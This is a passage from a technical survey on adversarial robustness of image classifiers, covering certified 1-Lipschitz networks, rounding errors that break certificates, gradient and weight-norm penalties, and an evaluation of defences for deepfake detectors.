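A 1-Lipschitz network trained in the ordinary way can still have margins close to zero, so the training loss has to ask for larger ones. The hinge loss does this directly:

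loss = max(0, √2·L·ε − m)

Here m is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, which is negative if the classifier is wrong. The loss reaches zero once the image has a certificate at radius ε. Another method subtracts √2·L·ε from the correct class's logit before computing the cross-entropy, so the correct class must lead by more than that amount to still rank first. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the amount is 0.20. GloRo, a training method by Klas Leino and colleagues, adds a class meaning "not certified", whose logit is the runner-up's plus √2·L·ε.

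Bounding the Lipschitz constant limits how fast the logits can change between examples of different classes, so larger margins for some images usually mean smaller ones for others. Some recent losses therefore stop rewarding increases in an image's margin once it is comfortably above the target, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the other images.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The highest certified accuracies in this line of work come from Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, published in January. LipNeXt avoids the problem with convolutions by not using them. Each of its blocks does the following:

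1. Add a learned number for each position in the image.
2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix.
3. Move some channels one position up, down, left or right, with values that leave one edge returning at the opposite edge.
4. Reverse the first multiplication, multiply by a second orthogonal matrix and add a constant to each channel.
5. Take the absolute value of some channels, three quarters by default, and leave the others unchanged.

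None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs, so the network is 1-Lipschitz at any depth. Only the shifts move information between positions. Without them, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Hu and colleagues also proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

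One method updates the orthogonal matrices directly and approximates the matrix exponential, which is slow to compute, with the first few terms of its series. This saves enough time to train networks with billions of weights. The approximation introduces small errors that build up, so the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the training data.

The table compares LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 with AOL, which uses nearly orthogonal layers, and BRONet, which builds orthogonal convolutions in the frequency domain. The networks in the last two rows were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

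| Network | Weights | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, extra images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

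Without extra images, the larger LipNeXt did better on clean images and at the smallest radius, but worse at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. The extra images helped at every radius and had a larger effect than the design. With them, BRONet gained 12 percentage points at 108/255, while the much larger LipNeXt was only 1.3 points ahead of it. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training data added about five points of certified accuracy, so improving certificates this way soon requires far more data.

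On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two radii.

| Network | Extra images | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 86 million weights | No | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, 86 million weights | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet, 51 million weights | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

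At radius 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a percentage point above the best earlier result, although LipNeXt used no extra images and BRONet did. The improvement at radius 1 is much larger, but the network is certifiably correct on fewer than one image in four. The 41.2% at 36/255 and the 22.4% at radius 1 come from separate ImageNet networks, each trained for its own radius.

These networks still improve as they get larger. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. In their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues decline to rank the available designs because the best choice depends on memory, computing time and the radius required. They use LipNeXt as their example of updating orthogonal matrices directly at scale.

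### The price of the guarantee

The most obvious drawback is lower accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt classified 92.7% of them correctly, which is close to the 93.6% of the adversarially trained model that leads the ℓ∞ comparison but below the 99.5% of the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, the LipNeXt with two billion weights classified only 57% correctly, and 41% when trained for radius 1.

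The accuracy figures for CIFAR-10's two leading approaches don't establish which is more robust. The adversarially trained model's 75.28% under AutoAttack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞, which allows perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1.74. LipNeXt's 81.7% is a proven lower bound, but for a much easier task, with perturbations of length up to only 0.141.

In return, the certificate takes little computation. The main alternative, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. A larger majority gives a larger certified radius. Brau and colleagues point out that this is also a Lipschitz method, because averaging over noise limits how fast the vote shares can change. That limit holds whatever the network, so smoothing works with any classifier. However, the vote is only a sample, so the certificate has some chance of being wrong,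 typically set at 0.1%, and each image takes thousands of runs of the network or more. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Its Lipschitz certificates were about 600 times faster to compute than comparable ones from smoothing.

The certificate also covers only changes that are small in the chosen norm. Shifting a picture slightly can change many pixel values by large amounts, so the shifted image usually falls outside the radius even though a person would hardly notice. Because the proof doesn't use the correct label, it can certify a wrong prediction too. In practice the defender receives an image that an attacker may already have altered. A certificate with radius ε then proves that the original has the same predicted class, provided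 the attacker changed it by less than ε. A larger change can put the image well inside the wrong class, where it can still have a valid certificate.

### When the arithmetic is wrong

Errors in computing the Lipschitz constant can invalidate a certificate. The usual way to find a spectral norm is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. If the estimate were 5% too low in each of 20 layers, the product would be 36% of its correct value, and the radii would be almost 2.8 times too large. Gram iteration, a newer method, avoids this error by approaching the norm from above.

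Ordinary programming mistakes can do more damage. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found several in the published code for GloRo. They trained an MNIST network with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel out, so the network's answers and its true Lipschitz constant barely changed. But the code mishandled the very small weights and computed a tiny constant. It reported that the network was correct and certified on 98.42% of test images at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

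They then wrote a certifier that uses exact fractions and verified its code with a proof checker. The proof still doesn't fully cover the network, because it assumes exact numbers and the network runs on rounded ones. Rounding can make the output jump by a small fixed amount between two almost identical inputs, so the network as run has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from the verified program. For normally trained networks using 32-bit numbers, he found them only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter. He also searched at the standard radii, using only images with whole brightness steps, and found none.

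Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz bound does not depend on added constants. With rounding, the large values lose digits that the subtraction cannot restore. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found a counterexample within that radius for 24 of them. For a CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of change, he found counterexamples to 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The true numbers may be higher, since his search could miss some.

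To fix this, he calculates how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere within the radius, and requires a margin large enough to cover that as well. The stricter test takes milliseconds per image and rejected every certificate he had refuted. It reduced certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network more precisely recovered most of the loss.

Murray tested fairly small networks without convolutions, and rounding may matter more for the largest networks. When he ran his networks with 16-bit numbers, false certificates appeared at radii of up to about 0.009, which is well below 0.141 but thousands of times larger than before. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits than the one Murray used. If the trained network also runs in bfloat16, its certificates need a rounding allowance like the one Murray calculates.

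## Penalising gradients and weight norms in training

The architecture of a 1-Lipschitz network prevents any slope above 1, regardless of training. Most methods called Lipschitz regularisation are less strict. They keep an ordinary architecture and add a term to the training loss that penalises steep slopes. This rarely gives a useful certificate, so researchers evaluate these methods, like adversarial training, by attacking the trained network.

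### Two kinds of penalty

*Gradient penalties* measure how steep the network is at the training images. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, studied a family of them. A basic member gives the training loss

L(x, y) + (λ/CN) · Σᵢ ‖∇ₓZᵢ(x)‖²

L is the cross-entropy loss, C is the number of classes, N is the number of input values, and Zᵢ(x) is the logit for class i. The term ‖∇ₓZᵢ(x)‖² is the sum of the squares of that logit's slopes with respect to each input value. Summing this term over all C classes and dividing by CN gives the average squared slope of one logit with respect to one input value. The constant λ weights this penalty relative to the cross-entropy loss. If λ is very large, a network that gives every image the same scores minimises the total loss.

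Computing the full sum takes an extra backward pass for every class, or 1,000 passes on ImageNet. Woods and colleagues instead picked one class at random for each image, and found that using two, four or eight classes made almost no difference.

*Layer penalties* depend only on the weights. For layers with weight matrices Wₖ, a typical loss is

L(x, y) + λ · Σₖ log ‖Wₖ‖

where ‖Wₖ‖ is the spectral norm of layer k. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so this term lowers the product bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant.

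A gradient penalty uses the true slope only at the training images, while a layer penalty covers every possible input through a bound that can be extremely loose. In *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) calculated product bounds between 10¹² and 10²³ for their networks. The steepest slope they measured on CIFAR-10 test images, in an undefended network, was 13.7. The true Lipschitz constant must lie between the measured slope and the bound, and Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018) warn in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* that the largest gradient over the training data can grossly underestimate it.

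### Why a smaller gradient should help

For a small perturbation δ, a first-order expansion of the loss gives

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇ₓL · δ

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the FGSM perturbation maximises the first-order increase in the loss L, raising it by about ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Under an ℓ2 budget, the largest increase is about ε‖∇ₓL‖₂. Halving the gradient therefore roughly halves the increase in loss that a small perturbation can cause. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi proved that one-step adversarial training is equivalent to adding ε times the gradient norm to the loss, apart from terms of order ε².

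The same expansion applies to the logits. If class y leads class j by a margin m, an attacker needs an ℓ2 perturbation of length about m / ‖∇Z_y − ∇Z_j‖ to close the gap. Smaller logit gradients increase this distance as long as the margin does not also shrink.

Robust networks have small gradients. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured ‖∇ₓL‖₁ on ImageNet images for Swin-B, a vision transformer. The average was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training.

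### Where the argument fails

The expansion describes the network only very near x, and a penalty at the training images does not constrain the network elsewhere. Suppose there are two training points, x = 0 in the negative class and x = 1 in the positive class, and the sign of a function gives the predicted class. All three functions below classify both points correctly, with values at or very near −1 and 1.

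| Function | Average squared slope at the data | Steepest slope | Shortest distance from a training point to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x − 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| tanh(100(x − 0.5)) | almost 0 | 100 | 0.5 |
| tanh(100(x − 0.1)) | almost 0 | 100 | 0.1 |

The last function is flat at both training points and climbs from −1 to 1 in a narrow band around x = 0.1. It incurs the same gradient penalty as the second function and a far lower one than the straight line, even though a perturbation of just over 0.1 is enough to change the class at x = 0. Penalising the steepest slope instead treats the second function as 50 times worse than the line, although the two are equally robust. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) make this point about global Lipschitz constants in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, noting that an ideal robust classifier is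 nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes.

Woods and colleagues found something similar in real networks. When they doubled the length of training, the average squared gradient fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and robustness did not improve.

The expansion also omits the curvature of the loss. Even where the gradient is zero, a perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about ½hε², where h is the curvature in that direction, so doubling ε quadruples this increase. One-step adversarial training, which matches a gradient penalty to first order, can fail completely at larger perturbations. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), CIFAR-10 networks trained with plain FGSM kept 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 but 0% at 8/255, although those at 8/255 still classified 84.89% of clean images correctly.

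A third problem is that scaling down the logits shrinks slopes and margins together. Dividing every logit by 10 makes the penalty on logit gradients 100 times smaller without moving the decision boundary. Cross-entropy discourages this, since reducing a margin from 5 to 0.5 in a two-class problem raises the loss from 0.007 to 0.47. How far the logits shrink depends on λ.

A network can lower a penalty on the gradient of its loss by scaling up its logits, which leaves the decision boundary where it was. With two classes, the size of this gradient is the size of the margin's gradient multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Multiplying the logits by 10 makes the margin ten times steeper, but if the margin was 5, it also reduces 1 − p from 0.007 to about 2 × 10⁻²², so the loss gradient practically vanishes.

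Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' measurements on an undefended ResNet-50 show that small input gradients can be misleading. Ten steps of PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 0.25%. On the few images it still classified correctly, the loss gradient norm ‖∇ₓL‖₁ averaged 0.03, compared with 3,021 on the others. Those images looked stable, but AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0%.

### Results from 2017 to 2021

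Hein and Andriushchenko penalised differences between logit gradients, ‖∇Zₗ − ∇Zₘ‖², averaged over all pairs of classes and all training images, and called this cross-Lipschitz regularisation. Adding the same function to every logit changes neither the predictions nor this penalty, but it can change a simpler penalty on each logit's gradient separately.

They tested it with an attack that treats the classifier as linear and then searches for the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, fooling 32-layer residual networks took ℓ2 perturbations two to three times longer than fooling the same networks trained with weight decay or dropout, two standard regularisers. Clean accuracy was slightly lower and training took about ten times as long. They reported the average length of successful perturbations rather than accuracy at a fixed budget, and a stronger attack could have found shorter ones. On smaller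 networks, the benefit was clear for MNIST and mixed for CIFAR-10.

*Parseval Networks* (2017) worked on the layers instead, keeping each weight matrix close to orthogonal. *Laplacian Networks* (2018) writes the penalty as (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖², with the update

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

The Parseval update replaces each singular value σ with σ(1 + β − βσ²). A value of 1 stays the same, and for small β, values slightly above 1 shrink and values below 1 grow. Where two branches of the network meet, a Parseval network takes their weighted average instead of their sum, because the sum of two 1-Lipschitz branches can have a Lipschitz constant of 2. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes the penalty as ensuring a spectral norm of at most 1, which no penalty can guarantee. If each of 30 layers had a spectral norm of 1.1, the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant would be about 17.

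Accounts disagree on how well Parseval networks worked. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that they had competitive clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs, and were more robust than ordinary networks. Woods and colleagues call the robustness gain negligible, because accuracy fell about as fast as an ordinary network's as the attack grew stronger. The method is more important as a forerunner of the orthogonal layers in certified networks than as an empirical defence.

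Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi combined one-step adversarial training with a penalty on the largest loss gradient in each training batch. This table gives the accuracy of a 34-layer ResNeXt network under ℓ2 PGD with a budget of 0.1.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.0% | 25.8% |
| One-step adversarial, FGSM | 75.4% | 43.7% |
| One-step adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.5% | 46.2% |
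| ℓ2 adversarial, largest-gradient penalty and tanh layer | 87.9% | 57.4% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training accounts for nearly all the improvement at this budget, a fifth of the usual 0.5. The last row also includes a tanh layer that squeezes the logits into a fixed range, so the table does not isolate the effect of the penalty. Such a layer can flatten gradients, which makes an attack harder to run without moving the decision boundary. However, an attack that uses only the network's decisions did no better than PGD, which is some evidence that flattened gradients do not explain the improvement.

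Woods and colleagues tested gradient penalties with and without adversarial training. Their attack used 450 steps to search for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the label. They measured robustness as the area between the curve of accuracy against perturbation size and the accuracy of guessing, so a larger area means greater robustness.

| ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robustness area |
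|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.2% | 0.0013 |
| Light gradient penalty | 92.4% | 0.0039 |
| Strong gradient penalty | 84.5% | 0.0083 |
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 0.0107 |
| Stronger penalty, smoother activation | 68.7% | 0.0151 |
| Penalty and adversarial training | 68.4% | 0.0197 |

The light penalty tripled the area without lowering clean accuracy. Much of the gain in the large areas lower in the table comes from perturbations well beyond the usual budget, so those areas are less impressive than they look. Adversarial training alone lost all predictive power at an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, and the combined method at about 3.9. If accuracy falls linearly up to those points, which roughly fits the reported areas, then at a budget of 0.5 adversarial training has an accuracy of about 64% and the combined method about 61%.

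Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021), in *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*, derived a bound on the spectral norm of a convolution that takes under a millisecond to compute. They added a penalty to PGD adversarial training equal to the sum of the bound's logarithm across layers. They tested the models against PGD (200 steps and ten restarts on the CIFAR datasets, 30 steps and five restarts on ImageNet) and a version of Carlini–Wagner with a fixed ℓ2 budget.

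| Test | Adversarial training | With layer penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 | 42.6% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner at 0.8 | 33.4% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 59.1% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD at 8/255 | 19.9% | 21.5% |
| ImageNet, clean | 50.9% | 51.9% |
| ImageNet, PGD at 8/255 | 11.8% | 12.3% |
| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner at 3 | 9.9% | 12.9% |

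The penalty helped most against ℓ2 attacks, which makes sense because the spectral norm measures ℓ2 stretching and the adversarial training had used ℓ∞ perturbations. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under PGD by three points but lowered clean accuracy by nearly six. Adversarial training with a larger budget might have produced a similar trade-off. Araujo and colleagues did not report results for a network with the layer penalty alone, so their results support the penalty only as an addition to adversarial training.

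### Gradient penalties under AutoAttack

By 2020 most researchers considered gradient penalties much weaker than adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues revisited the question with modern networks and AutoAttack. Their loss is close to the first-order expansion itself:

0.8 · L(x, y) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₁

Here ε is 4/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet, and σ = 0.225 accounts for pixel scaling. They trained Swin-B on clean images with this loss and compared it with a leading adversarial training recipe that used three PGD steps per image.

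| Swin-B on ImageNet | Clean | AutoAttack at 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty came within half a percentage point of adversarial training at the smallest perturbation budget and within five points at the standard one, and it took about 63% as much computing time per batch. The comparison at small budgets slightly favours the penalty, because the adversarial training used a budget of 4/255 throughout.

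Success or collapse depended on the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced ReLU in a ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, which have a similar shape but no sharp corner at zero, and trained all three versions identically.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Gradient penalty: clean / AutoAttack at 4/255 | Adversarial training: clean / AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% / 6.82% | 59.46% / 31.60% |
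| GeLU | 60.34% / 30.00% | 59.34% / 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% / 30.58% | 60.58% / 33.40% |

Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, its input gradient is constant within each region and jumps at the edges. Training follows the derivative of the penalty, which does not capture these jumps. With a smooth activation, the input gradient changes gradually and training can reduce it. Woods and colleagues had earlier seen a milder form of this effect on CIFAR-10, where rounding off the corner of ReLU raised the robustness area from 0.0102 to 0.0125 at similar clean accuracy. Even in smooth networks, accuracy could fall sharply without both an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a low initial learning rate, which may explain some of the earlier disappointing results.

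On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, a small residual network trained with the penalty had 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05% for adversarial training, and was eight percentage points more accurate on clean images. Both AutoAttack results are far below the 75.28% of the best adversarially trained model, so the comparison shows only that the penalty can come close to a modest baseline on CIFAR-10.

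The remaining gap seems to come from how the networks behave away from the clean images. At the clean images, the two Swin-B networks had the same average ℓ2 gradient norm, 0.31, and almost the same curvature relative to it. Along the path to an adversarial image, both quantities rose faster in the penalised network. Applying the penalty at perturbed images for one epoch, starting from the adversarially trained network, closed the gap and gave 56.49%. But that requires running the attack during training, which the penalty was supposed to avoid.

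The gradient penalty avoided the collapse of one-step adversarial training, although the two methods are equivalent to first order. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained Swin-B with FGSM, it eventually reached 52% accuracy against FGSM but only 9.78% against 100-step PGD. Unlike a gradient penalty, FGSM training can reward a network for curving its loss surface so that the loss is low at the single perturbed point but not at others nearby.

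### Why a standard attack is often enough

A penalty acts only during training. The finished classifier has no random step and runs no optimisation on the incoming image, so an attacker can compute the gradient of the entire system by backpropagation. Any attack on the classifier therefore also targets the defence, and there is little difference between defence-unaware and adaptive attacks. The classifier also satisfies AutoAttack's assumption of a fixed network.

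Robustness has to be measured with a strong attack, because weaker ones can overstate it. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the best one-step method kept 51.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The accuracy of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' penalised CIFAR-10 network fell by seven points between similar tests. Araujo and colleagues' PGD results may be too high by a similar amount, though this would not necessarily change which of their two methods does better.

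The main remaining risk is that a gradient penalty can make gradients small or saturated without moving the decision boundary. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that this is unlikely to inflate robustness measured with AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, an attack that needs no gradients. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also relies on AutoAttack, citing earlier defences that only masked their gradients. Woods and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, and suspected that one of their scores for a ReLU network was too high because its gradients were hard for the attack to follow.

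Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several further checks on their Swin-B network. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding the attacks that the standard version omits raised it by 0.08. Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation budget grew, as it should if the attack is working. PGD perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy, while those computed on the penalised network left it with 54%. If the penalty had merely hidden the gradients, the transferred perturbations would probably have done more damage than the direct attack.

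## Both defences tested on a deepfake detector

*Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors*, by Apurva Gandhi and Shomik Jain, tests both deep image prior and gradient penalties on deepfake detection. Researchers have mostly tested the two defences on different images, classifiers and attacks, so the results are hard to compare. A deepfake is an image or video in which a neural network has replaced one person's face with another's, and a detector is a classifier with two classes, real and fake. An attacker usually wants a fake to pass as real, so Gandhi and Jain perturbed only the fake images.

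### Detectors and attacks

The dataset had 5,000 real photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and 5,000 fakes. Gandhi and Jain made all the fakes with the Few-Shot Face Translation GAN, a program that needs only one picture of each person. They trained two standard convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, on three quarters of the images and tested them on the remaining 2,500, half of which were real. VGG classified 99.7% of the test images correctly and ResNet 93.2%. Because all the fakes came from one program, the networks may have learned to detect traces specific to that program, and could do much worse on other deepfakes.

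FGSM changed each pixel value by 0.02, or about five brightness steps. Gandhi and Jain set κ to 200 in the Carlini–Wagner attack, which made the target a "real" logit 200 higher than the "fake" one, far more than is needed to change the label. They computed the perturbations on the detector under test for the white-box tests and on the other detector for the black-box tests. The table gives the share of fakes that each detector still recognised.

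| Detector | No attack | FGSM, black-box | FGSM, white-box | Carlini–Wagner, black-box | Carlini–Wagner, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.7% | 8.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.4% | 20.8% | 7.5% | 4.6% | 0.0% |

The black-box attacker knew a lot, because both detectors were trained on the same images. The shared training data probably helped the perturbations transfer. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, compared 60 detectors and found that a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded 19 percentage points more often when the detectors had the same training data.

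### Four strengths of gradient penalty

Gandhi and Jain then trained four more ResNets, each with a different weight λ on the logit-gradient penalty that Woods and colleagues had studied. The second column below covers real and fake images, and the others cover only fakes.

| λ | Clean images | FGSM, black-box | FGSM, white-box | Carlini–Wagner, black-box | Carlini–Wagner, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
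| No penalty | 93.2% | 20.8% | 7.5% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 42.2% | 26.5% | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 94.1% | 17.8% | 12.7% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 87.5% | 53.2% | 9.0% | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| 5,000 | 96.2% | 12.8% | 1.9% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Average with penalty | 93.2% | 31.5% | 12.5% | 14.3% | 0.5% |

On average, the penalty raised black-box accuracy by about ten points for both attacks and did not reduce accuracy on clean images. *Fooling Deepfake Detectors* (2020), an article from the university's engineering school, USC Viterbi, called this "encouraging but not game-changing". Gandhi and Jain considered the penalised detectors impractical.

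The individual rows make even the modest average gain doubtful. Accuracy did not rise steadily with λ. Under black-box FGSM, it went from 42.2% to 17.8%, then to 53.2% and 12.8% as λ increased. Two of the four penalised networks did worse than the one without a penalty. The network with the strongest penalty had the lowest accuracy under both kinds of FGSM and the highest on clean images, although a strong penalty normally lowers accuracy on clean images.

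Each row describes a single trained network. With 1,250 test fakes, the sampling error on each accuracy is less than three points either way, so the networks do differ. But a second network trained with the same λ from other random weights might also have scored very differently, and without repeats nobody can separate the effect of λ from luck in training. If λ made no difference, the four penalised networks would amount to repeats, and their standard deviation under black-box FGSM is 19 points, almost twice the average gain. The black-box Carlini–Wagner results are a little more convincing because all four penalised networks beat the ordinary one, but this would happen one time in five even if the penalty did nothing.

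ResNet-18 uses ReLU, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later found that gradient penalties work badly with that activation. This may explain some of the erratic results.

The black-box gains could also have arisen because a penalised ResNet became less similar to the one VGG network that produced all the perturbations. It may be no harder to attack with perturbations from other networks. Mamede and colleagues show that testing with a single source can be misleading. Perturbations computed on one other detector succeeded 19.5% of the time on average with their Carlini–Wagner variant, and only 7.2% with a version of AutoAttack. Yet for 64.5% of images, at least one perturbation from a pool of dissimilar detectors succeeded. An attacker would have to find out which one works, for instance by trying them in turn.

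The white-box Carlini–Wagner results are almost no use for judging the penalty, although they look the worst. The attack has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so a more robust network would be one that takes larger perturbations to fool, and Gandhi and Jain did not report the sizes. White-box FGSM does have a fixed limit, which makes it a fairer comparison. Under that attack, the penalised networks ranged from 1.9% to 26.5%, compared with 7.5% without a penalty.

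### Deep image prior on 100 images

For the second defence, Gandhi and Jain fitted an untrained U-Net, a convolutional network with skip connections, to each image and classified its output at iteration 6,000. The outputs were slightly blurry, so they first trained the ResNet for ten more epochs on images of which about 40% were blurred. The extra training alone did not protect the detector, which recognised at most 17% of attacked fakes without the U-Net.

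Fitting took about 30 minutes per image, so they tested only 100 images: 10 clean real ones, 10 clean fakes and 80 attacked fakes. The attacked fakes covered both attacks in both the white-box and the black-box setting, with 10 images that had fooled the detector and 10 that had not for each of the four combinations. They tried two thresholds for the probability above which an image counted as real.

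| Images | Number | Correct without purifier | Correct at threshold 0.5 | Correct at threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, clean | 10 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Fake, clean | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fake, attack had succeeded | 40 | 0 | 40 | 38 |
| Fake, attack had failed | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

This effect is far larger than the penalty's, and too large to be chance, but the small sample leaves wide uncertainty about each kind of attack. At the lower threshold, the defence got all ten successful attacks right in three of the four combinations, and eight of ten for white-box FGSM. If the true success rate is p, the chance of getting ten out of ten is p¹⁰, which is 2.5% when p is 0.69, so a perfect score on ten images gives a 95% interval from about 69% to 100%. Pooling the four combinations gives 38 out of 40, with an interval from about 83% to 99%. For the real images, 9 out of 10 gives an interval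 from about 55% to almost 100%.

The real images deserve more weight than their number suggests, because this detector tends to classify unfinished reconstructions as fake. Gandhi and Jain plotted an example in which the output for an FGSM image stayed firmly in the fake class until around iteration 5,000, then moved towards "real" as the perturbation returned. The output for a real photograph reached "real" much earlier. The defence therefore has to stop after the detector starts classifying real faces as real, but before it does the same for attacked fakes.

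The overall accuracy of 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that classified all 100 images as fake would get 90 of them right. The area under the ROC curve, 99.2%, is better evidence that the defence did more than label every blurry picture a fake. It means that the real image received the higher "real" score in about 893 of the 900 possible pairs of a real and a fake image.

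Gandhi and Jain argue that flagging a real image is generally less of a problem than missing a fake. Whether that holds depends on how many of the images are fake. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 images, of which 100 are fake. At the rates measured with the lower threshold, the defence would catch about 98 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 990 real photographs, or about ten false alarms per fake caught. The reported precision of 98.9% was measured on a sample with nine fakes for every real image.

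### How far to trust the result

Gandhi and Jain chose iteration 6,000 after trying iterations from 2,500 to 7,500, and they do not mention using separate images to choose it. If they used the same 100 images, the reported accuracies are probably too high, because the stopping point that scores best on a small sample does so partly by chance. Comparing two thresholds on those images adds to the problem. They also tested only one strength of FGSM and one setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack, although Kattamis and colleagues had found that the best stopping point depends on the kind and strength of attack.

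The blur-trained ResNet recognised 0.1% of fakes under the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack, or about one image in the test set, yet the sample includes a group of ten fakes that it recognised under that attack. Gandhi and Jain do not explain this discrepancy. They may have reused perturbations computed on the ResNet before its extra training, which would make the "white-box" attacks in this part weaker than true white-box attacks. The main result, which concerns images that did fool the detector, would be less affected.

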